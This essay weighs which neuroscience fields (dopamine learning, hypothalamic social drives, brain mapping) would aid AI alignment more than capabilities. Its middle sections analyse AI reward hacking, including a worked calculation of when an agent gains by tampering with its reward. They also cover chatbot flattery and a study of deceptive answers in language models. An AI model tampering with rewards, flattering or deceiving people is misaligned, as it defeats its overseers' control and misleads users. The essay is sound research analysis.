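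In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), from Namboodiri's group, taught mice that a tone predicted sugar water. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials to learn this, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed only about 9. The total training time was about the same, so the second group learned just as quickly with a tenth of the trials. The dopamine response to the tone scaled the same way, appearing after 36 trials with the shorter wait and 3.6 with the longer one. Burke and colleagues found similar scaling when the tone predicted a shock. eLife's *A matter of time* describes work on rats that also makes timing, rather than the probability of reward, central to learning.

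Standard TD learning does not predict this rule, because the modeller chooses the size of each correction. But a modeller could make the correction proportional to the time since the last reward without changing the equation for δ. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the usual theory is incomplete than that dopamine is not a prediction error.

The brain's wiring also supports the temporal difference (TD) theory of dopamine. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, used light to stimulate one type of neuron in the striatum of untrained mice. Dopamine neurons fired more when the stimulation began and less when it stopped, much as expected if they subtract V(s) from γV(s′). The circuit seems to do this subtraction without training. Namboodiri replies in Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*,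 that the finding does not completely rule out his own theory. Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory did the work, says that TD errors are only part of how animals learn from reward.

Dopamine has other functions. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* reviews evidence that dopamine affects learning and also affects movement within seconds, which makes any one dopamine signal hard to interpret. The neuroscientist Kauê Costa has found signs that dopamine helps animals infer what will happen next, according to a profile by Vergano (2026).

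No AI company is known to have changed a system because of any of these findings. The nearest thing to it is Namboodiri's plan to find out whether his theory could help AI learn faster from fewer experiences (UCSF, 2026). That would be valuable, but the mouse results give only limited reason to expect it, because the mice with rarer rewards needed fewer of them but no less time. Engineers can already make a network learn more from each example by increasing its learning rate, but large changes to its weights can make it unstable or cause catastrophic forgetting. The rule that Burke and colleagues found specifies how large the changes should be, but not how a big network could avoid these problems.

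### Learning from reward and computing reward

So far, the reward in every experiment has been juice, water or sugar, and nobody has had to explain why the animal wanted it. Byrnes thinks this is typical of the field and a serious mistake for AI safety. He distinguishes how the brain learns from reward (question A) from what the brain's reward function is (question B). In the TD equation, A concerns what the learner does with r, and B concerns where r comes from.

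Byrnes says neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on question A and practically none directly on question B. He thinks the two are nearly independent, because a researcher studying how a rat learns needs only one thing it likes and one thing it dislikes, such as cheese and electric shocks. He also thinks question B matters much more for alignment, because the reward function is where a designer could influence what a brain-like AGI comes to want.

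The experiments above support him on the imbalance. Schultz and colleagues listed access to a measure of reward first among the things a brain would need to compute a TD error, but their model took that measure as given. Campbell and colleagues replaced natural rewards with stimulation of dopamine fibres by light. The dopamine neurons still developed a response to the smell that came before the stimulation, and a dip when the stimulation failed to come. Both effects were small, but they show that researchers can make progress on question A while ignoring question B. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain sets a reward's value.

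Some dopamine research does address question B, however. In a 2014 model, Keramati and Gutkin defined reward as whatever brings the body closer to its ideal state, so water is rewarding to a thirsty animal but not to one that has drunk enough. Marblestone describes in Asterisk how a young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Recordings show that its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorised song than expected. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. These findings show what the bird's brain rewards and when, which is an answer to question B. But researchers could interpret the recordings only because work on question A had taught them what dopamine signals look like.

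Marblestone's other example is the fruit fly, which has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own part of the fly's learning centre. If mammals have something similar, question B may have many answers, one for each signal. Researchers have also begun to trace circuits in the hypothalamus that make company or mating rewarding to mice.

The two questions are also less independent than Byrnes suggests when researchers infer rewards from behaviour. Mineault and colleagues include this method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, among the ways to discover the brain's reward functions, but it requires assumptions about how the animal learns and chooses. Suppose a mouse takes one drop of water now instead of four drops in three seconds. Campbell and colleagues estimated a discount factor of 0.53 per second, which makes the four drops worth 4 × 0.53³ ≈ 0.6 of a drop now, so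 taking the one drop makes sense. Another laboratory's estimate of about 0.9 makes them worth 4 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9 drops. A researcher who used that figure might wrongly conclude that the mouse barely values extra water.

### Predicting reward hacking

Another reason to study question A is that it could help people predict *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point per step by working honestly. It could also spend ten steps tampering with its scoring system, earning nothing, and then collect 10 points per step forever. Tampering is worth more if 10 × γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, that is, if γ is above about 0.79. An agent with a γ of 0.9 therefore gains by tampering, while an agent with the same reward function and a γ of 0.5 does not. A designer who knew only the answer to question B could not tell which of the two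 would gain.

Animals hack their rewards too. Schultz and colleagues note that rats will press a bar to stimulate their own dopamine pathways, and often prefer this to food and sex. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects. TD learning suggests that such a reward may be so hard to give up because the brain never fully learns to predict it. If a drug adds a fixed amount to the prediction error δ regardless of how well the brain predicts the drug, δ never falls to zero, and the estimated value of taking the drug keeps rising.

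These are real insights, but they give a safety funder little reason to pay for more recordings from the basal ganglia. The tampering calculation needs no brain data, and developers can study reward hacking directly in AI systems, where they can change the learning rule and run the test again. A developer who correctly predicts that a system will tamper with its reward still has to find a better reward or a way to block the tampering. Distributional reinforcement learning may be more useful, because a system that predicts the worst outcomes and not only the average can avoid rare disasters, but AI researchers already have that method.

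Byrnes is therefore right about which question matters more for alignment, though he overstates how little work there is on question B and how separate it is from question A. More research on how the basal ganglia learn from reward would probably help capabilities slightly more than alignment. It would most likely help AI systems learn from fewer experiences, but AI researchers would probably find most such improvements without it. The effect is small enough that research on addiction or Parkinson's disease should go ahead without much worry about AI.

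A funder who wants to improve alignment should look for studies of the reward itself. One rough test is whether an experiment would work just as well if pulses of light replaced whatever the animal wants. The experiments with juice and sugar water mostly would, so they mostly concern question A. The songbird experiments would not, because their main finding is what the bird's brain treats as a reward.

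## Research on social instincts in the hypothalamus and brainstem

Most people are pleased when a friend is pleased, even if they gain nothing else from it. If developers could give an AI system a similar reward, it might care about people even when nobody was checking. Byrnes thinks innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem compute this reward in people, and has spent years trying to work out how they could do it.

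### Rewarding a concept that no gene can point to

Genes can build a circuit that rewards sugar because sugar acts on much the same receptors in every tongue. They can't build one for "my friend is pleased" in the same way, because the cortex learns who a person's friends are, and no gene could specify in advance which neurons will represent them. Byrnes compares the contents of the cortex to a vast list of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294". The steering subsystem somehow has to respond to the right ones.

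In Asterisk, Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, but his hypothalamus has no innate representation of a scientist, or even of respect. He calls this a version of the *symbol grounding problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's question of how abstract symbols connect to the things they stand for.

A crude innate cue can sometimes solve the problem. Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with a detector for moments when one object sets another moving. The object that causes the movement is often a hand, so the model learns what hands look like. It then relies on people's tendency to look towards hands to learn which way a face is looking. But a friend's pleasure often has no visible cue, such as when the friend is in another city.

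### Thought assessors

Byrnes's solution is a set of predictors he calls *thought assessors*. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict a single innate reaction, such as crying, getting goosebumps or running away. He suspects the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and neighbouring regions such as the amygdala.

In his account of laughter, a circuit in the hypothalamus makes a baby laugh when it detects mild signs of danger, such as tickling, but no serious ones. Researchers have found circuits of this kind in tickled rats. While the baby laughs, a thought assessor strengthens its connections from whichever neurons helped predict the laughter and weakens the rest. As the child grows up, the cortex learns more abstract kinds of harmless threat, such as a rude joke or an awkward silence, and the assessor learns to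 forecast laughter from those too. The steering subsystem can then act on the forecast as if someone had tickled the child.

These forecasts change the reward itself. Byrnes explains why this matters in *Social drives 1* (2025) with the example of someone who sees a large spider and then shuts their eyes. If the innate circuit punished only the sight of spiders, the punishment would stop, and the person would learn that shutting their eyes solves the problem. But a thought assessor can keep forecasting fear for as long as the person believes the spider is there. The steering subsystem then continues to issue a real punishment, so the person never learns to ignore hidden spiders.

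### How the same parts could produce sympathy

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) describes how Byrnes thinks forecasts in the brain lead to sympathy. The brainstem has rough innate detectors for faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. Any of them can switch on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of another person". A thought assessor learns to forecast this signal, so thinking of an absent friend can also switch it on.

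Another thought assessor learns to forecast the child's own pleasure. In an invented example, its connections start at 0, and each active connection changes by half the forecast error. The child eats ice cream in the kitchen, the innate pleasure signal is 1, and two concepts are active in the cortex, "delight" and "kitchen". The forecast was 0, so both connections rise to 0.5. The next day the child is in the kitchen without ice cream or pleasure. The assessor forecasts 0.5 but the signal is 0, so the connection from "kitchen" falls to 0.25. After many days of both kinds, the connection from "delight" approaches 1 and the one from "kitchen" approaches 0.

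Byrnes proposes that when the child watches a sister open a present, the person signal briefly draws attention away from the child's own bodily feelings. The cortex's concepts for feelings then settle on what fits the scene, the sister's delight, and the assessor forecasts pleasure. The steering subsystem receives this forecast and the person signal, which together indicate that someone else seems pleased, so it doesn't need to represent sisters or presents.

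The child may not be feeling any pleasure when the assessor forecasts it, so the forecast would count as an error and the assessor would gradually stop responding to other people's delight. To avoid this, Byrnes proposes that the assessor learns only while the child is attending to their own body. At other times it makes forecasts but doesn't update.

Finally, the steering subsystem turns the other person's apparent pleasure into a reward. Leaving out a lot of detail, the rule is roughly

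reward = importance × friendliness × apparent pleasure

Importance measures how much seems to be at stake with the other person, which Byrnes links to brief surges of bodily arousal. Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Suppose someone in pain has an apparent pleasure of −4. If the importance is 1 and the person is a friend with a friendliness of 0.5, the reward is −2, so the observer feels bad and wants to help. If the person is instead an enemy with a friendliness of −0.5, the reward is +2, and the observer enjoys seeing them in pain. Doubling the importance doubles either reaction.

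Byrnes considers the innate detectors and the learned predictors "rock-solid". He is fairly confident about the shifts of attention but calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know which neurons set friendliness, but he guesses that two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do.

### Sympathy reward and approval reward

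In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides this circuit's output into four kinds of reward, based on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to be happy with you |
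| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

*Sympathy reward* and *approval reward* come from the same circuit in different situations. Eye contact strongly activates the innate detectors, and someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you. If your friends tend to look pleased at these moments, you learn to want their good opinion as well as their happiness. Since thoughts can also trigger the reward, just imagining a friend's approval feels good. Byrnes thinks pride and much of people's wish to follow social norms come from this.

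Byrnes's theory explains an impressive amount of behaviour with one circuit, but it is flexible enough to explain almost anything. For example, he suggests that some people care much more about approval than about others' suffering because they react strongly to eye contact but weakly to a distant voice. Someone with the opposite traits would fit the theory equally well. Only brain measurements can settle whether evolution used one circuit for these behaviours or, as he acknowledges is possible, two, three or seven.

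### What experiments on animals have found

In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Liu, Rahman and colleagues in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard studied something like loneliness in mice. They housed adult female littermates from six strains alone for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes. In every strain, the mice interacted more after longer isolation, though the effect was much stronger in some strains than in others. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. Mice therefore seek company much as they seek food or water, until they have had enough.

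The team recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus. One group of neurons was active while a mouse was alone and fell quiet soon after a reunion, and a second group became active during the reunion. When the researchers used light to activate the first group in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. The mice also avoided a chamber where the light came on, which suggests that the signal is unpleasant. Suppressing these neurons in isolated mice made their reunions less intense. Each of these tests used seven to eleven animals.

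These experiments show that a small set of hypothalamic neurons can make an animal want company, but not that it cares how its companions feel. The mice needed touch to tell whether others were present, and an animal may want company even if it bullies its companions. Liu and colleagues also have not found Byrnes's person signal, which he guessed came from the same part of the hypothalamus. That signal should respond to any member of the species, but the reunion neurons were highly specific to reunions and did not respond in the same way to an unfamiliar female or a pup.

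David Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology studied how an innate drive combines with touch. In *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025) used light to activate hypothalamic neurons in male mice. The mice sang and tried to mount whatever they touched, including other males, toy mice and balls. Numbing their faces prevented the mounting, but removing only their whiskers did not. They also did not mount if the stimulation ended before they touched anything.

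To find where the brain combines the drive with touch, the team recorded 2,300 neurons in nine brain regions of 14 mice during stimulation alone, touch alone and both together. In one small region of the thalamus, about 40 per cent of neurons responded more strongly to the combination than to either alone, compared with 5 to 15 per cent elsewhere. In about 70 per cent of those thalamic neurons, the response to the combination was greater than the sum of the two separate responses. For example, a neuron might fire 3 extra spikes per second during stimulation, 5 during touch and 16 during both.

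The result supports Byrnes's view that innate circuits work with crude cues, since an internal drive gave the touch of a ball a social meaning. But mating differs from kindness, and these circuits responded to direct touch, so the experiment did not require a learned concept of another animal's feelings.

The songbirds discussed in the previous section are a closer case, because something they have learned does control a reward. Their dopamine neurons respond to how well a note matches a song the bird has memorised. Marblestone suggests that the bird first builds a kind of thought assessor for the match and then uses it to train its singing. However, people can't compare a friend's pleasure with a recording of it in the direct way that a bird can compare two sounds.

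Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which shows that even a small brain can have many separate teaching signals, as Byrnes's theory requires. The steering subsystem of mice has a great many cell types, so it could easily include specialised social circuits. But neither finding shows whether any of these signals or cells concern the welfare of others.

Byrnes cites experiments in which some rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat and released trapped rats they were on friendly terms with. He admits that his circuit isn't needed to explain this behavior, because rats might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. To test the theory, he suggests finding an innate detector for members of an animal's own species, tracing where it sends its signals, and studying those targets one at a time. The theory's central claim about how brains represent other people's feelings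 remains a hypothesis until someone does this.

### Turning an instinct into a reward function

If a developer builds a brain-like AGI, somebody will have to write its reward function. Byrnes has called for a research field for designing these functions, because he thinks nobody yet knows which one would produce good motives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he imagines developers who already have a powerful system that lies and cheats for reward and ask him what to change.

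Byrnes would leave out schadenfreude and provocation, perhaps by fixing friendliness at a positive value. Sympathy reward alone would still be dangerous, since a powerful system that wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone down and drug them. Adding approval reward could restrain it, because people would disapprove. But a system that only wanted approval might flatter people or brainwash them into adoring it. Byrnes hopes some balance between the two would give the system a sincere pride in being honest and helpful, though he doesn't know the right balance.

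The system would also have to recognise what people feel. One option is to give it emotions and copy the brain's method. Another is to let it learn about emotions by watching people, perhaps in online videos. Researchers would then search its network for the concepts it has formed. Byrnes leans towards the second option. If it works, interpretability tools would do part of what thought assessors do in the brain, and developers would need less biological detail than the research on mice might suggest.

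Developers must also decide when to stop teaching the system. If people keep correcting its sense of what is good, it will eventually meet situations where their corrections are mistaken or easy to manipulate. If they stop, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes thinks developers will mostly have to accept the first problem. His preferred plan is to build a system that loves finding the truth and telling people about it, even when they don't want to hear it, and that advises them on the dangers of AI. He expects this to fail but thinks his other options are worse.

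### What AI researchers have tried so far

Some AI researchers have used much simpler methods to build agents that care about one another. In 2017, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer studied games like the stag hunt. Suppose two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. A hare is worth 3 to the hunter who catches it. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both go after it, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. A selfish hunter should choose the stag only if the other hunter is more than 75 per cent likely to choose it too, because 75 per cent of 4 is 3.

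Suppose the first hunter's reward is the average of what the two receive. Choosing the stag is then worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p), and choosing the hare is worth 1.5p + 3(1 − p), so the stag is better when p is above 37.5 per cent. An agent that cares about its partner will therefore risk cooperating at a much lower chance that the partner cooperates too. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that making even one agent care in this way made groups more likely to reach the good outcome.

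In this game, the programmer can copy the partner's score into the agent's reward. No such score exists for a person's welfare, which is the problem that thought assessors are supposed to solve. These agents don't face that problem, so they are useful for studying what would happen if a developer had already solved it.

*Self-other overlap fine-tuning* draws on evidence that people use some of the same brain activity to represent their own feelings and other people's. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Marc Carauleanu and colleagues gave language models pairs of similar prompts, one about the model itself and one about somebody else, and adjusted the models so that the two prompts produced more similar internal activity. In one test, they told a model that somebody planned to burgle one of two rooms and asked which room it would point out. They counted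 pointing to the room with the cheaper object as deception.

| Model size | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| 27 billion parameters | 100% | 9.3% |
| 78 billion parameters | 100% | 2.7% |

The training had little effect on the models' general abilities, so c is probably close to zero for this technique. Its benefit for alignment is less clear. Misleading a burglar is not obviously wrong, and a model that learns to answer such questions truthfully may still deceive people in other situations. The method also can't be applied too strongly, because an assistant needs to understand that it knows things its user doesn't.

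Another problem, suggested by Byrnes's spider example, is that self-other overlap changes how a model represents people but adds no lasting reward for treating them well. If later training rewarded deception, the model could learn to represent itself and others separately again. Developers could repeat the fine-tuning, but they would be working against the rest of the training. Researchers could test how long the honesty lasts by continuing to reward deception after the fine-tuning.

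### The case for looking for values in the brain

Some people doubt that brain research is the way to give AI systems good values. The blog post *Neuroscience and Alignment* argues that researchers should study the human brain directly because it is the only working example of a system with human values. They could then test their theories of what people value against measurements instead of relying on philosophical argument. The post also argues that brains and artificial neural networks share basic principles, which would make discoveries about one easier to apply to the other.

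The post argues that neuroscience would be needed in either of two cases. If human values depend on a few mechanisms that can be separated from the rest of the brain, researchers should find those mechanisms. If values instead depend on almost everything in the brain, training a chatbot on people's preferences will probably miss something essential, and only a copy of a whole brain would be safe.

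The second half of this argument is too strong. An AI system doesn't need to reproduce all of human morality to be safe, just as a good accountant doesn't need to share all of a client's values. Avoiding serious harm, telling the truth and accepting correction might be enough. A commenter on the post also points out that finding values in a brain requires knowing what to look for, which may be most of the problem. The post's author agrees that researchers should start with a theory of what values do and then look for the mechanism.

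Marblestone wants to compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, which is one reason for a proposal to map the brain wiring of five species. He notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has become more hopeful about alignment because a mother's instincts let a baby influence someone far more capable than itself. Marblestone thinks brain research could turn this idea into a speculative research programme. But he warns against overselling it, since even a full understanding of how the brain steers a person might not apply to a superintelligence.

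### Objections to building on human instincts

People with normal social instincts have kept slaves and fought wars. Byrnes replies that developers needn't copy every instinct and can omit the ones behind spite. But his own theory implies that omitting them would not remove all cruelty. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and people can escape that feeling by looking away, by thinking of the victim as less than human or by persuading themselves that the victim is fine. An AI system could learn to do the same. It could also extend sympathy too far and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Leaving out spite might also damage sympathy, because a system that has never felt an emotion may be worse at recognising it in others.

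Even a kind person's values might change in a much more powerful mind. A commenter on *Neuroscience and Alignment* compares human morality to a puddle that fits its hole perfectly. Moving a person's decision-making into a brain 357 times larger would change the hole, so their morality might change too. The post's author replies that most people would probably still not want to kill their friends and family, and that researchers can study which conditions keep values stable.

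If people are honest mainly because someone might catch them lying, an AI system too powerful for anyone to catch would have no reason to be honest. Byrnes considers this worry and notices that he dislikes lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, and that he will happily annoy people when he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride in one's own honesty can persist despite a great imbalance of power, but won't do so automatically. But he has spent his life among people of roughly equal power, so his experience is weak evidence about a system with no equals.

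Another objection is that today's most capable AI systems do not learn this way. They first learn to predict text that people wrote, which already contains a great deal about friendship, shame and kindness. Byrnes argued in July 2026 that these models still get most of their capabilities from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. His theory matters most if a different kind of AI overtakes them, as he expects.

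However, there is already some overlap. When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings, they often train a separate network to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. This network resembles a thought assessor, since it learns from human reactions and produces rewards in new situations. It also has the weakness Byrnes expects of approval reward, because a chatbot that learns to please its judges may flatter them. But developers discovered flattery by testing chatbots and can work on it the same way, so research on the hypothalamus would have to offer them more than testing does.

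### Could this research increase capabilities or manipulation?

Better reward design could make AI more capable. Marblestone explains that an animal can't learn from survival or reproduction alone, because those outcomes come too late. Evolution therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, such as play and exploration, which teach skills the animal will need later. Engineers have long struggled to train agents whose rewards are rare, and a good account of these rewards might help them. This makes curiosity and play riskier subjects for a safety funder than compassion, even though the same parts of the brain may produce all three.

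Social rewards could also improve capabilities if they led an AI system to pay attention to people and learn from them. This effect is probably smaller, because developers can already train models on enormous amounts of human conversation. Byrnes's example of sociopaths also suggests that a system doesn't need social instincts to understand people.

A company could use findings about approval reward to design an AI companion that manipulates lonely people into talking longer, but it can learn what keeps them talking from its own customers, without any neuroscience. A less obvious risk is that people could manipulate the AI. Byrnes points out that anyone who cares about your feelings gives you a reason to exaggerate them. If a user pretends to be desperate, a sympathetic assistant might help when it should refuse. Developers would need to test for this before relying on sympathy as a safeguard.

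### Alignment-leaning, but probably with a small effect

Of the fields discussed so far, this one is the most likely to help alignment more than capabilities. A finding about how the brain comes to value other people's happiness would be useful mainly to someone who wanted an AI system to value it too. It would help little in making the system learn faster.

The expected benefit is still modest, because several things have to go right. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that powerful AI will be brain-like and, if it is, a one in five chance that developers would successfully use a reward function based on these circuits. A project that produced the necessary understanding a year earlier would then have an expected a of 12 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.24 months, or about a week. These numbers are guesses, but an effect of this size can justify funding a cheap project if c is close to zero. The project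 could also have medical benefits, since Liu and colleagues' results are relevant to the harm that isolation does to people.

A funder should be selective within the field. Many laboratories already study mating, aggression and parenting in mice, and studying one more circuit of that kind would add little to safety. Far fewer researchers study how a learned concept comes to control an innate reward, the part of Byrnes's theory that matters most for AI and has the least evidence. A good first experiment would test whether the thought of an absent companion activates the same hypothalamic neurons as the companion's touch.

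Simulations could test another part of the theory without new brain data. Researchers could build small agents with Byrnes's sympathy circuit, give some of them much more power than the others, and see whether the powerful agents still help the weaker ones when they no longer benefit from it. If the sympathy disappeared even in a simple simulation, researchers would have much less reason to copy the circuit into a powerful AI.

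## Mapping the brain's wiring (connectomics)

To find Byrnes's sympathy circuit today, a neuroscientist would have to inject a tracer into one small group of neurons, see where their fibres go, and repeat the process there. A *connectome*, a map of the neurons in a brain or brain region and their connections, would show all these connections at once. It would also show the wiring of the cortex and hippocampus, which might help people build more capable AI. Byrnes argued in 2023 that connectomics would help alignment more than capabilities, and that people who worry about AI should therefore support it.

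### From a block of tissue to a wiring diagram

Some of a neuron's branches are too thin for an ordinary light microscope to tell apart from their neighbours, so most connectomes come from electron microscope images. Technicians preserve and stain the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph every slice. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for a fruit fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Software then aligns the images into a three-dimensional block and traces each neuron through it. One widely used tracing program starts from a single pixel and works outwards to find the rest of the cell. It is a convolutional network, a design partly inspired by cats' brains.

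The software can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge several neurons into one. People have to find and fix these errors, a process called *proofreading*. In one project on mouse cortex, people made more than a million corrections to trace about 1,500 neurons thoroughly, or over 600 per neuron.

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is developing a method that needs less proofreading and works with light microscopes. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a piece of mouse hippocampus. The team injected a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 small proteins. Every neuron took up a random few of the viruses, usually three to six, and the resulting combination of proteins served as its barcode. The team then sliced the tissue and soaked it in a gel that swelled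 to five times its original width, which made even synapses large enough to see. They stained and photographed the proteins a few at a time, over seven rounds.

Barcodes help most where a slice is missing or damaged. Suppose the software follows a fibre with proteins 1, 4 and 9 to the edge of a gap. On the far side are two fibres, one with proteins 1, 4 and 9 and the other with 2, 4 and 11. The software can join the original fibre to the first of these without human help. In the test, barcodes let it trace a labelled neuron eight times as far before making a mistake. Eighteen proteins allow 262,143 combinations. Giving each of a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons its own combination would take at least 27 proteins, though neurons that are far apart could share a combination.

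### What researchers had mapped by late 2026

The largest complete connectome by number of neurons is a male fruit fly's, which Google and the Janelia Research Campus published in September 2026 after a decade of work. Januszewski and Jain explain in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that the connectome includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the senses to the muscles.

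| Brain or region | Neurons | Connections | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly larva | 3,000 | 65,000 connected pairs | Complete |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 139,000 | 50 million synapses | Complete |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,000 | 125 million synapses | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | | | Proofreading under way |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 1,500 traced thoroughly | 500 million synapses | Partly proofread |
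| Mouse, whole brain | 70 million | | Not yet mapped |

A mouse's brain is about 6,500 times as large as a fly's. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that photographing a mouse brain would keep 20 electron microscopes busy for about five years. Proofreading would cost far more, because Wellcome estimated it would take around 100,000 person-years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes how E11 Bio hopes to reduce these costs.

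| Step | Cost with electron microscopes | Saving Payne expects | Cost after the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 10-fold | $30 million |
| Aligning images and tracing neurons | $800 million | 10- to 100-fold | $8 million to $80 million |
| Proofreading | $7 billion to $21 billion | Nearly all of it | Close to zero |

If every saving came through, mapping the first whole mouse brain would cost roughly $40 million to $110 million. Later ones would cost less because the equipment would already exist. In 2024, Payne predicted a whole mouse brain map within five years. The 2025 test covered a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so the volume mapped has to grow 50,000-fold. Even at E11 Bio's target of a tenfold increase every year, that would take nearly five years from the test, until about 2030.

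Money is another obstacle. The New York Times (2025) reported that Congress had cut funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the US programme that pays for much of the work on mice, by 40 per cent in 2024, and that another cut of 20 per cent followed in 2025. Mapping whole primate connectomes in the 2020s now looks very unlikely, though in 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy" to hope for this.

### Byrnes's argument for connectomics

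The argument depends on what a map records in different parts of the brain. The delivery-time program in the first section learned to multiply the distance by 8. Someone who found the 8 in the program would learn how long the vans take per kilometre, but not that the program had reached 8 by adding 0.01 × gap × distance after a trip, because many other rules would have led to the same number. Byrnes thinks a map of the cortex is mostly a very long list of such numbers, which records what one animal learned during its life and gives only indirect clues about the learning rule. He adds that neuroscientists have already described the structure of the cortex in a vast number of papers, so one more map would not add much.

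In the hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, the wiring is largely the innate design itself. Researchers have traced the circuits there that are linked to well-studied diseases, such as the hunger circuits that matter for obesity, but have had little reason to trace the rest by hand. A cheap map would cover them all. Byrnes would swap 20 papers based on brain scans for one that traces connections. He doesn't think a map would be enough, since people would still have to interpret it and run experiments. He also values connectomes as a step towards emulating whole brains.

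He is probably right about the hypothalamus, but he may underestimate what a map can reveal about learning. In September 2026, a team led by Columbia University published a map of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain. This region resembles the cerebellum and learns to predict what the fish will sense. By combining the map with other data, the team produced what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. Although an animal's memories come from experience, the pathways that bring teaching signals to its synapses are largely innate, and a map shows those too. In the delivery program, this would be like finding the connection that carries the gap back to the number being adjusted.

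The Allen Institute's model of cortical learning, described earlier, also started from two types of synapse in a map of mouse cortex. Neither example gives engineers a better learning rule than backpropagation, and the fish's circuit is much simpler than the cortex. But both examples make it risky to assume that maps of brain areas involved in learning are useless for capabilities.

### Five brains for $150 million

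So far, the large maps of mammal brains have covered pieces of cortex, which is the wrong place to look if Byrnes is right. Money is also going into mapping the hippocampus, another learning area. Google Research is helping to map it in mice, in one of 11 projects under a $150 million US government programme.

Marblestone and Payne proposed a different priority in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (2025). Their Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative would spend $150 million of public money over five years to map the brains of five small mammals with contrasting social lives. These would be a male and a female laboratory mouse, a prairie vole (which bonds with a single mate), a tree shrew (which is territorial), and a naked mole-rat (which lives in large cooperative colonies). Wiring shared by all five might be basic to mammals' motivation, while differences might help explain why some species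 are more cooperative than others.

In the first year of the plan, the team would set up its microscopes and release a ten-cubic-millimetre sample. It would finish the male mouse brain in the second year. In the third, it would label the reward circuits and release an online viewer that any AI laboratory could search. In the fourth, it would add the three other species and hold an event where alignment researchers would look for steering circuits in the data. In the final year, it would finish the datasets and open the facility to outside users.

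About $50 million would pay for equipment and $100 million for running costs, an average of $30 million per brain. That is below the range calculated above for a first mouse, so the budget leaves little room for setbacks. Marblestone and Payne also have a stake in the plan. Payne leads E11 Bio, which is developing the technology, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation that set up E11 Bio.

One animal of each kind may also be too few. If the vole's wiring differs from the mouse's, the cause could be the vole's social life, its diet, that particular vole's history, or a mistake in the map. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (a 2026 study of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading) reports that differences in how people made the maps caused about as much variation as differences between the flies. Several prairie voles and several meadow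 voles, a closely related species that doesn't form lasting bonds, would give a cleaner comparison than five very different animals.

### Flourish and the tenfold claim

The largest recent investment went to Flourish, which has a different goal. It wants to find the core algorithm of the cortex, partly through connectomics, and use it to build AI that needs much less power than large language models. Byrnes hopes people discover that algorithm last. Flourish raised $500 million in June 2026, about a fifth of it from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). That is more than three times the budget of the proposed initiative.

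Investors can be wrong, so this money is better evidence of what people will attempt than of what they will achieve. Wired's coverage of Flourish mentioned a more concrete result, a network based on a fly's brain that was ten times as efficient as a transformer. The claim very probably comes from *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025). R. Jacob Vogelstein, who co-wrote the paper, worked at Catalio, a fund that later invested in Flourish.

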